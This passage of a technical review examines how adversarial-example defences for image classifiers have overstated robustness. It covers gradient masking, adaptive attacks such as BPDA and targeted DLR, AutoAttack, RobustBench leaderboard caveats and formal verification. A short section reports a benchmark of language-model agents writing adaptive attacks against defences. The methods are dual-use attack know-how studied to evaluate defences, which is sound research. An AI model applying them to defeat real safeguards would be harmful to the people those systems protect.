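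Designers of defences responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are built with full knowledge of the defence. Almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether this had solved the problem. They chose 13 defences from ICLR and two similar conferences to cover different ideas, and circumvented all 13 with existing tools. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

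Sometimes better settings for the same attack were enough to lower the reported accuracy. One defence, an ensemble of networks trained to disagree, had a reported accuracy of 48% at ε = 0.01 under ten attack steps. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and using three restarts lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves back towards it, lowered accuracy to 0% after a few repetitions.

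Croce and Hein ran the same attack, AutoAttack, on every network instead of tailoring one to each. They tested 49 deterministic networks, most of them trained for the ℓ∞ limit, and 48 had lower robust accuracy than reported. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it using a PGD attack with 180 restarts. Thirteen networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30.

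In the main results for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, 18 of 28 networks lost less than 6 points of robust accuracy, typically about 3, and the other ten lost between 11.5 and 40. This gap suggests that the small and large losses have different causes. Slightly too few steps or restarts in the original attack can explain a small loss, but a large one means the original attack was failing on a large share of the images.

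High clean accuracy was a warning sign in this sample, where all seven networks above 89.7% lost at least 15 points of robust accuracy under the stronger attacks. This isn't a general rule, since networks trained on millions of generated images now combine 93% clean accuracy with robust accuracy above 70%. The two highest reported robust accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of the plain adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues.

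Randomised defences did worse. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per attack step to handle the randomness and lowered robust accuracy in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

Adversarial training has held up better than the alternatives, but it has well-known drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size, doesn't carry over to other threat models and lowers clean accuracy.

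### When an added defence makes adversarial training worse

Combining adversarial training with another defence can make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training depends on an attack that finds adversarial examples at every training step. If the added defence breaks that attack, the network trains on images that are easier than they should be.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns brightness values into ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the designers' attack, then lowered it to 30% using BPDA. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy under their attack. The original results already showed a sign of the problem, because adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy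 to 67%, while the designers' attack with full access to the model lowered it only to 80%.

A more extreme case is k-winners-take-all, an activation function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the outputs are 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, the layer passes on 0.90 and 0.50. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third output to 0.51, the layer passes on the third output instead of the second, so the signal to the next layer jumps. Tramèr and colleagues found such jumps in the loss after changes to the image of less than 0.1% of the brightness range. The gradient describes the loss only in the small region between two jumps.

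The k-winners-take-all activation function introduces jumps in a network's output to defeat gradient attacks. The paper proposing it reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient by averaging over 20,000 random changes at each step. After 100 steps, their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, so the activation function had destroyed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

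ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.8% with adversarial training, but Croce and Hein measured 26.3% on 1,000 test images. PixelDefend uses a generative model to try to remove adversarial changes from images. Athalye and colleagues found that adding it to adversarial training gave no extra robustness.

Mixup inference leaves training almost unchanged. At test time, it makes 15 blends, each 60% test image and 40% another image, then classifies them and averages the scores. Blending shrinks an adversarial change of 8/255 to 4.8/255, which should weaken the attack. The underlying network, which had its own form of adversarial training, scored 42.5% without mixup inference and roughly 57% with it under the designers' adaptive attack.

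That attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting changes. If each run fails, their average will probably fail too. Tramèr and colleagues instead backpropagated through the whole blending procedure at every step, so each gradient accounted for the blends. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9% and the gain had shrunk from about 14.5 points to 1.4. They expected more steps or restarts to reduce it further.

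### Training methods that mislead the attack's loss

None of these explanations applies to a method that changes only the training loss or the training examples, because the finished network is still an ordinary differentiable network. The cause is often the loss function that the attack maximises. Results from Croce and Hein make it possible to follow robust accuracy as the attack improves. In the table below, the second attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and the third aims at nine wrong classes in turn:

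| CIFAR-10 network | Reported | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra photographs (Carmon and colleagues) | 62.5 | 61.74 | 60.64 | 59.54 | 59.53 |
| Early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 58 | 57.00 | 55.72 | 53.43 | 53.42 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.28 | 54.04 | 53.10 | 53.08 |
| Plain (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
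| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.40 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 36.58 | 29.73 | 26.93 |
| Feature Scatter | 60.6 | 64.42 | 48.96 | 37.29 | 36.64 |
| Fixed class centres, with adversarial training | 55.0 | 57.07 | 44.56 | 43.50 | 43.48 |
| Ding and colleagues | 47.18 | 50.12 | 50.26 | 41.74 | 41.44 |

For the first four networks, the choice of loss changes the result by less than 4 points. For Zhang and Xu's network, switching from cross-entropy to DLR removes 22 points, and targeting specific classes removes another 12. The DLR column also used five restarts, but restarts alone rarely matter that much. The rest of AutoAttack removes only one more point. The original evaluation gave a figure close to the cross-entropy result, and a researcher using only cross-entropy PGD would have placed this network almost 10 points above the best of the first four.

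On the network by Ding and colleagues, by contrast, DLR does no better than cross-entropy, and almost the whole drop in accuracy comes from attacks aimed at specific classes. Their method trains the network to keep each image far from the decision boundary. An untargeted attack tends to move toward whichever wrong class is currently ahead, and this network seems to resist moves toward that class better than moves toward the others.

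A 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues on alternatives to cross-entropy proposed a defence that pulls the features of each training image towards a fixed centre for its class. At test time, the network picks the class with the nearest centre. Pang and colleagues turned the distances into class scores, and Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap that large, the cross-entropy gradient can vanish.

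Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The attackers then stopped using the scores and moved each image's features directly towards the centre of a wrong class, which cut accuracy to below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. Croce and Hein saw the same pattern in a version without adversarial training, whose accuracy was 89.48% under a cross-entropy attack and 0% under a targeted DLR attack. With adversarial training, the defence reached 43.48%, about the same as adversarial training alone, so the new loss contributed nothing measurable.

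Badly scaled output scores don't always lead to a badly inflated claim. The network by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack because its gradients vanished, but its published robust accuracy was only 43.17%. AutoAttack lowered that to 40.22%, an ordinary 3-point correction, because the published evaluation had evidently not relied on the cross-entropy gradient.

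**Logit pairing** can make gradient attacks fail for a related reason, as can label smoothing without adversarial training. Logit pairing penalizes a network for giving different raw scores to two images, such as a photograph and its attacked version. The network can lower the penalty by becoming stable or by making its scores uninformative near the training images. Mosbach and colleagues showed in 2018 that such penalties could make PGD fail and that the attack's success depended heavily on its step size.

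**MART** is a 2020 method that gives more weight to images the network finds difficult. Its loss resembles that of TRADES:

$$L_{\mathrm{MART}} = -\ln p_y(x') - \ln\Big(1 - \max_{i \ne y} p_i(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x),\, p(x')\big)$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, and p gives the network's class probabilities. The second term penalises a high probability for the most probable wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) reduces the stability penalty for easy images. If the network gives the correct class of the clean image a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.1, and if the probability is 0.3, the factor is 0.7.

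One MART network's robust accuracy fell from 71.1% under PGD-20 to 60.6% under stronger attacks. This 10.5-point drop is three to four times the usual correction, but the network is still clearly robust. PGD-20 overstated the method's benefit, though part of that benefit was real. The second term of MART's loss is a plausible cause, although the drop alone can't confirm it. That term shapes the network's probabilities around a single competing class, which could leave cross-entropy a poor guide to the other classes.

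GAIRAT also reweights the training images. In Gomes's tests, its lead over an ordinary adversarially trained network with extra data shrank from 7.5 points under PGD to 1.5 under AutoAttack. A 1.5-point lead is too small to mean much on about 200 test images. The cause of the drop, the scale of the raw scores, is better established for GAIRAT than for MART.

**Using a margin loss in the training attack** produces a similar gap. The margin loss, also called the Carlini–Wagner loss, is often a good choice for testing, but using it to make training examples is riskier. In one comparison, robust accuracy fell from 54.7% under a weaker attack to 48.8% under a stronger one.

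This loss compares only the correct class's score with the highest wrong one, so the network learns mostly from attacks towards the nearest competing class. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes how the two parts of the loss can also conflict through "imbalanced gradients", where one part's gradient dominates and sends the attack in a poor direction. An attack that separates the two parts reportedly beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. If that result is correct, even the AutoAttack scores of networks trained this way may be too high.

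**TRADES** is robust in its published form, with a correction of 3.35 points, but other TRADES networks may not be. Talluri cites a 2025 paper by another group led by Li, which found gradient masking in TRADES at certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. That paper checks how close the attack has come to a point where the gradient offers no further improvement, and it proposes adding random Gaussian noise to the training images as a remedy. Tuning TRADES by PGD accuracy may therefore select settings that mask gradients.

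### MeanSparse: a gain that disappeared

Most of the examples so far are from 2018 to 2021, before AutoAttack became standard. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, improved a network's AutoAttack score without improving its robustness.

It adds an operator to a network after adversarial training. In each feature channel, the operator replaces values close to the channel's mean with the mean itself. If the mean is 0.5 and the operator's range is 0.2 on either side, values of 0.4 and 0.6 both become 0.5, while 0.8 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but give an attacker something to exploit.

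The operator also removes gradient information. It outputs 0.5 for every feature value inside the range, so the derivative there is zero. An attacker could push a feature from 0.6 to 0.75, where it starts to affect the classification, but can't learn this from the gradient at 0.6. BPDA solves this problem by treating the operator as the identity function on the backward pass.

RobustBench lists both the original and the modified network for CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images:

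| CIFAR-100 network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original WRN-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| With MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to raise robust accuracy by 2.1 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. AutoAttack's own PGD with BPDA then lowered the MeanSparse network's score by 2.5 points, to 0.4 points below the original network's. The leaderboard now ranks it second, behind the original.

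The claimed gain disappears, but the 0.4-point deficit is too small to show that the operator does harm, and both scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The zero derivatives don't affect AutoAttack's Square Attack, but that attack is often too weak to find the adversarial examples that a blocked gradient attack misses.

This makes it hard to accept the method's other results when AutoAttack is the only evidence for them. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse network has a reported AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%, 1.6 points above the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues. That lead is smaller than the error that AutoAttack missed on CIFAR-100.

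### A 2026 claim of robustness without adversarial training

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without training on adversarial examples. That would beat Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% and use 358 times less training compute.

Habibi and colleagues' network represents its internal features as oscillators, each a direction on a circle. In every block, the image and neighbouring oscillators repeatedly turn each oscillator, which should stop a local disturbance from spreading. Habibi and colleagues first train the network without labels to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then train it on labels in the ordinary way. The oscillators start in random directions, so the same image can get slightly different scores each time.

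For this reason, they used AutoAttack's version for randomised networks, which runs only two of its attacks, untargeted PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR. They averaged 20 gradients per step and added several other attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 86.81 |
| AutoAttack for randomised networks | 76.63 |
| PGD, 10 steps, five restarts | 79.80 |
| PGD, 100 steps, five restarts | 76.10 |
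| Square Attack | 81.81 |
| Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59 |

The last row undermines the headline figure, because an attack built without access to the network fools it more often than attacks with full access to its gradients. This is a classic sign of gradient masking. Transfer attacks are usually weak, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so one that beats PGD suggests that PGD is performing badly.

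Robust accuracy can't exceed the lowest score under any valid attack, so it is at most 70.59%, already below that of the best adversarially trained network. Combining the attacks could lower this limit. The transfer attack removes 16.2 points of accuracy and 100-step PGD removes 10.7, so if they fooled completely different images, about 60% would remain. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their main result isn't a worst case and that stronger attacks may lower it.

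They interpret two other results as evidence against masking. Accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps, and the gradient-free Square Attack does worse than the gradient attacks. Both are weak evidence, because an attack can still improve with more steps when masking only partly blocks it, and gradient-free attacks often miss adversarial examples, especially when random outputs make it hard to tell whether a change helped.

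The evaluation lacks several obvious tests: a targeted attack, a check of whether accuracy reaches zero as ε grows, and an attack designed for the oscillators, for example one that replaces their repeated updates with something smoother on the backward pass. It also omits the full AutoAttack, which would be easy to apply to the version of the network that starts from fixed directions and has no randomness. That version scored 76.81% under the same reduced protocol.

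When the network's oscillators rotate in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rises to 92.06% and robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the two-dimensional version is more robust because its oscillators constrain each other more tightly. But the same gap would appear if the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist for the two-dimensional network. Trying adversarial examples made on the four-dimensional network against the two-dimensional one would test this. It would be a much stronger transfer attack than using examples made on a ResNet-50, because the two networks are almost the same.

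Two runs in the table reached 75.85% and 30.13% robust accuracy even though their listed settings were the same. The gap could come from a real difference in robustness, or from an attack that worked on one run and mostly failed on the other.

The comparison with other randomised defences is also inconclusive. Habibi and colleagues compare their result with 71.29% for a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations. But Talluri cites a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues in which such defences collapsed once the attack computed gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness.

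The oscillator network is harder to fool with these attacks than an ordinary ResNet-50, which scored 0.31%. It is still unclear whether the network is robust, because no one has yet attacked it with the same effort that went into breaking earlier defences.

### Can language models write the adaptive attacks?

That effort limits how many defences can be attacked again. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences they studied. Language-model agents offer a new way to try to automate them, since they can read a defence's code, write an attack and run it.

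Talluri summarises a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues that measured how often such agents succeed. The best agent broke 75% of simplified defences written as exercises, but only 13% of defences in their original research code. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% for the exercises and 21% for the research code. Research code depends on particular library versions and is often confusingly structured, so much of the difficulty may be getting it to run correctly.

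The original study appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, but these figures come second-hand from a single-author review. They also describe models from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. A successful attack by an agent is as convincing as one by a person, because anyone can check the adversarial examples. Because the agents' success rate was only 13% or 21%, a failed attack was weak evidence of robustness.

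### Claimed and surviving gains

The final table compares the robust accuracy each trick seemed to add with the gain that remained under the strongest attack discussed here. Unless the second column lists another baseline, the baseline is the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 47.04% robust accuracy as reported and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The networks differ in size and training length, so the named trick doesn't account for the whole gain. TRADES, for example, also benefited from early stopping. MART and the margin loss have no matching baseline here, and their robust accuracy dropped by 10.5 and 5.9 points, respectively.

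| Trick | Baseline | Claimed gain | Surviving gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra pseudo-labelled photographs | Plain | +15.5 | +15.5 |
| Early stopping | Plain | +11.0 | +9.4 |
| TRADES | Plain | +9.4 | +9.0 |
| GAIRAT | Ordinary network with extra data | +7.5 | +1.5 (about 200 images) |
| Mixup inference | Same network without it | about +14.5 | at most +1.4 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | Same network without it | +2.1 | −0.4 |
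| Fixed class centres, with adversarial training | Plain | +8.0 | −0.6 |
| Oscillator network | Best network of Bartoldson and colleagues | +2.9 | −3.1 or worse |
| Feature Scatter | Plain | +13.6 | −7.4 |
| Zhang and Xu | Plain | +21.7 | −7.6 |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Plain, 47% in the same study | +33 | −17 |
| Wang and Zhang | Plain | +19.9 | −17.1 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Plain | +5.8 | −17.7 |
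| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Plain | +3.0 | −43.9 |

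## What leaderboard differences can and cannot show

Entries on a public leaderboard differ in several settings at once, as in the last table but on a larger scale. An entry's rank therefore reflects the combined effect of its network, data, loss and schedule.

### Entries that differ in several ways

The CIFAR-100 ranking of RobustBench has 38 entries, with scores from 42.66% down to 18.95%. Entries from the same paper show how much of that range has nothing to do with a new training method:

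| Paper and what differs | Higher entry | Lower entry | Places apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 with and without extra photographs | 36.88 | 30.03 | 20 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-70-16 or PreActResNet-18, both with 1 million generated images | 34.64 | 28.50 | 21 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 or WRN-28-10, both with 50 million generated images | 42.67 | 38.83 | 4 |

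Extra data or a larger network can move an entry by about 20 places, more than half the length of the table. Even the pairs of entries that show this may not isolate one factor. For instance, Gowal and colleagues preferred a different learning-rate schedule for large networks when they had extra data.

The leaderboard's column for extra data doesn't count generated images. Ten entries trained on between 1 million and 50 million generated images are still listed as using no extra data. The highest entry with neither extra photographs nor generated images is in 13th place, with 32.52% robust accuracy. A new method trained on only the original 50,000 images could therefore be the best one without added images and still score ten percentage points below the top entry.

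A transformer, the XCiT-L12 of Debenedetti and colleagues, ranks ninth with 35.08%, just ahead of the WRN-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with a million generated images. The XCiT recipe starts with pre-training on ImageNet, so the two networks differ in training images as well as architecture, and the lead may not be due to the transformer.

The fourth and fifth entries allow a closer comparison because both are WRN-28-10s trained with 50 million generated images. The fourth, which uses a modified version of the Kullback–Leibler loss, leads by 0.35 points, about what two identical runs might differ by. It also leads the 15th entry, an older WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images, by 7 points. Most of that lead can't come from the loss, because the fifth entry leads the 15th by nearly as much.

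Three of the top eight entries are ensembles that combine a ResNet-152 with a robust WRN-70-16. The one in sixth place has 85.21% clean accuracy, 10 points more than the top entry, and 38.72% robust accuracy, 4 points less. Its rank depends only on robust accuracy. The two entries for this ensemble method are 3.6 points apart, and the higher one is built on a network trained with 50 million generated images.

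Some entries also use a slightly different limit. Three CIFAR-100 entries from one 2021 paper are listed with ε = 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. It is unclear from the listing whether this applies to training, testing or both. The best of the three falls from 62.55% clean accuracy to 30.20% robust accuracy. If the smaller limit was used in testing, that is about 4 points for each 1/255, so testing at 8/255 would lower its robust accuracy by roughly 0.4 points. It would then drop from 26th place to 27th, behind a network with 30.03%. This matters little when entries are several points apart, but many neighbouring entries are closer than 0.4 points.

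The last entry, a PreActResNet-18 by Rice and colleagues, has 53.83% clean and 18.95% robust accuracy. Their paper recommended early stopping, but this network is probably an overfitted one from the end of training, so its rank is not evidence about early stopping. In the paper's learning curves for CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-10 was 28.1% at the best checkpoint and 21.4% at the end. The entry's accuracy under AutoAttack is about 2.5 points below the final figure, which is an ordinary gap for plain adversarial training. A gap of 9 points from the best checkpoint would be unusually large.

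### The "best known" score and the warning flag

RobustBench sorts its entries by best known robust accuracy, so a stronger attack can lower an entry's rank. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly to keep designers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack. The project's README describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

In the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, 16 of the 98 robust entries have a best known score below their AutoAttack score:

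| CIFAR-10 entry | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered it | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven networks from the team of Gowal and Rebuffi | 56.86 to 66.58 | 0.01 to 0.13 lower | Another targeted attack (MultiTargeted) | No |
| MixedNUTS, an ensemble | 70.08 | 69.71 | An adaptive version of AutoAttack | No |
| MeanSparse on a WRN-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | PGD with BPDA | No |
| MeanSparse on a modified WRN-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | PGD with BPDA | No |
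| Neural ODE block on a WRN-70-16 | 71.28 | 64.20 | Adversarial examples from the network without the block | Yes |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 | Mainly Square Attack with 30 restarts | Yes |

The neural ODE entry computes part of its features by solving a differential equation. Its designers added this step to an existing network by Rebuffi and colleagues that had 66.56% robust accuracy, and under AutoAttack the new network appeared to gain almost 5 points. But adversarial examples made on the original network also fooled the new one, and when these were combined with AutoAttack, the new network scored 2.4 points below the original.

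The flag marks the two entries with the largest errors in the table but neither MeanSparse entry, where the error was 2 to 3 points. For 31 of the 98 entries, mostly older ones, the flag is listed as "unknown". A flag is therefore a good reason to distrust a score, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the score is right.

The same applies to entries with equal figures in both columns, including 34 of the 38 on CIFAR-100. Either a stronger attack did not lower the score, or nobody has submitted one.

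### When the choice of attack reverses an order

A leaderboard at least applies the same attack to every entry. Papers often compare networks under PGD alone, and the result can then favour the wrong one. Reznik and colleagues list 17 robust ImageNet classifiers with their accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images at ε = 4/255. Two of them change places:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
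| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-50-2 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| XCiT-S12 | 26.3 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |

The WRN-50-2 leads by 2.4 points under PGD-100 and trails by 0.7 under AutoAttack. With only 1,000 images, these differences may be due to chance.

The lead under AutoAttack is 7 images. That is at least twice its standard error only if the two networks disagree on no more than 12 images, which is hardly possible for such different architectures. The lead under PGD is 24 images, for which the limit is 144. Disagreement that low is also unlikely, since even the checkpoints that Rebuffi and colleagues took from a single CIFAR-10 run disagreed on at least 18% of the images. Neither lead is therefore large enough to show which network is more robust.

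The change between the two attacks is better supported. AutoAttack fools the WRN-50-2 on 60 more images than PGD-100 does, and the XCiT-S12 on 29 more. If AutoAttack also fools each network on every image where PGD-100 does, at most 89 images contribute to the difference between these two drops, and the standard error of that difference is at most 0.94 points. The difference is 3.1 points, more than three times its standard error. PGD-100 does seem to overestimate the robustness of the WRN-50-2 more than that of the XCiT-S12, although the effect may be exaggerated because this pair stands out among 136 possible pairs.

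Across all 17 networks, robust accuracy is 1.1 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100. A lead of a few points under PGD can therefore disappear under AutoAttack without any unusual masking. The two attacks still rank the networks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.994 and only two of the 136 pairs reversed. But the networks span more than 20 points of robust accuracy, so most pairs are too far apart to switch order. They also all come from the top of an AutoAttack leaderboard, which excludes the networks whose robust accuracy PGD overestimates most.

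The ranking can also depend on the perturbation size ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks at ten values of ε. Under the ℓ2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. At the usual 4/255, one ImageNet network leads another by 53.9% to 45.2%, but it falls behind at a larger limit.

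That was the only ℓ∞ pair they observed changing order above the usual limit, so most of the ℓ∞ changes must happen below it. At ε = 0 the ranking is by clean accuracy, so we should expect some reordering as ε grows.

Changing the type of limit has a larger effect. A CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ∞ scored 66.5% under that limit and 9.1% under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes. A network trained for ℓ1 scored 35.5% under the ℓ∞ limit and 52.0% under the ℓ1 limit. A high rank on an ℓ∞ leaderboard is very weak evidence of robustness under other threat models.

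### How much error AutoAttack leaves

For a small lead, the important question is how far an AutoAttack score might be above the true robust accuracy. One way to look for remaining error is to check whether the later attacks in the set still find anything. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with different components switched off. Their success rates under the ℓ∞ limit correspond to these robust accuracies:

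| Network | APGD-CE only | With targeted APGD | With FAB | With Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-28-10 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 61.2 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| XCiT-L12 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Sparse ResNet-18 with obfuscated gradients | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 13.7 |

On the first three networks, the two PGD variants break all but one of the images that the full set of attacks breaks, using about a fifth of the queries (forward and backward passes). On the fourth, Square Attack lowers accuracy by almost 10 more points. Because it was still finding so many adversarial examples, true robust accuracy is probably below 13.7%.

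Melis and colleagues question whether the last two attacks are worth the computation on ordinary robust networks. They probably aren't if only the score matters. But Square Attack also triggers the warning flag, and without it a researcher would have to know in advance that a network doesn't mask its gradients.

Four attacks that give the same robust accuracy could all miss the same vulnerable images, so new attacks are a stronger test. AutoAttack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100. MALT, an attack described in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed et al., 2024), instead chooses its targets by assuming that the network is almost linear near the image.

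Suppose the correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 3. Each unit of change to the image can reduce the lead over A by at most 1 and the lead over B by at most 3. Under the linear assumption, an attacker needs a change of 2 units to reach class A but only 1 to reach class B, even though B has the lower score. An attack that targets only the highest-scoring classes could miss a target like B.

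MALT ran more than five times faster than AutoAttack and beat it on several robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, though sometimes by very little. It lowered the measured robust accuracy of the top CIFAR-100 entry from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000, and that of the fifth entry from 38.83% to 38.77%, a difference of six images.

Scionis and colleagues searched more broadly with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the network. A single run therefore estimates robust accuracy at every ε, as the share of images whose smallest known change is larger than ε. They used 17 networks to choose a combination of these attacks and tested it on 13 others, allowing up to 12,000 queries per image.

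Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was still slightly better, by 0.2 points on average over the 13 networks. Under ℓ2, AutoAttack found robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average, and almost 5 points lower on one ImageNet network. Across all 30 networks, the new combination never lowered an AutoAttack score by more than 0.5 points.

AutoAttack's larger errors under ℓ2 appeared on 13 networks that weren't trained for that limit, so they don't necessarily indicate a problem with the ℓ2 leaderboard. Twelve were trained for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ0, which restricts the number of changed pixels. The study's four ℓ2-trained networks were among the 17 used to choose the attacks. On those four, the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points, even though the choice of attacks should have favoured the new combination.

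For an ordinary adversarially trained network, tested at the perturbation limit used in training, the known remaining error is usually about a tenth of a percentage point, much less than the variation between training runs. It can reach several points when a defence adds an operation that blocks or distorts gradients. The tests by Scionis and colleagues can't show how large the error is in those cases, because every attack in their pool uses gradients.

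### Proving a lower bound

Only a proof can rule out adversarial examples that every attack has missed. Formal verification, which gives the lower bounds on robust accuracy, tries to prove that the correct class keeps the highest score under every allowed change to the input.

A tiny network shows how this works. Let an attacker change a single input by δ, between −1 and 1, and let the network have two ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, δ) and h₂ = max(0, −δ). The correct class leads the wrong one by

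$$m = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

A fast verifier bounds each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on m is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and it fails to prove robustness. But the units can't both be 1, because one is zero whenever the other is positive.

An exact verifier treats the two cases separately. If δ is positive or zero, h₂ = 0 and m = 1.5 − δ, which is at least 0.5. If δ is negative, h₁ = 0 and m = 1.5 + δ, which is also more than 0. The network is robust at this input, so no attack could find an adversarial example.

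Every ReLU unit that an allowed change can switch on or off may double the number of cases to check, so 100 such units give up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases. A single early layer of a WRN-28-10 has 163,840 units. Exact methods can rule out many cases without checking them, but the number left still grows exponentially in the worst case. Fast methods avoid this growth, but the ranges they compute become looser with every layer, until the bound proves almost nothing.

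Designers can get around this by training a network so that fast bounds stay tight. One such network, a five-layer model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% provable robust accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 40 of the 10,000 images. This result and the similar one for handwritten digits are the most direct evidence that AutoAttack can closely estimate true robust accuracy.

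This evidence comes from networks that are easy to verify, however, and such networks perform much worse. The five-layer network reaches only 44.73% clean accuracy. A ResNet-18 in the same table reaches 85.71% clean accuracy and 52.48% under AutoAttack, but its robust accuracy is not proven. For the large networks at the top of the leaderboard, the case for AutoAttack is still that other attacks have not done much better.

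### The clean accuracy that robust networks give up

RobustBench lists clean accuracy but doesn't use it for ranking, so many users would prefer some lower-ranked models to ones above them. For example, two of the 2021 entries with ε = 0.031 are WRN-34-10s from the same paper, and the lower-ranked one has 2.2 points less robust accuracy but 9.6 points more clean accuracy.

To measure what robustness costs, *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust networks with ordinarily trained ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, against three baselines:

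| Leaderboard | Best ordinary network | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

The first column overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary networks also have different architectures and often far more training data. The second column is better in principle, but 94 of its 184 matches use a related architecture, not the same one.

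On CIFAR-100, some of these substitutes appear to be wrong. The benchmark lists a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its baseline. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the accuracy the benchmark lists for a WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10. Using the benchmark's CIFAR-100 figure for an ordinary WRN-28-10, 80.75%, would reduce the gap to about 6 points. The same mistake would explain the largest gap in that column, 34.48 points. The last column avoids the problem, but it covers only ten networks for CIFAR-100.

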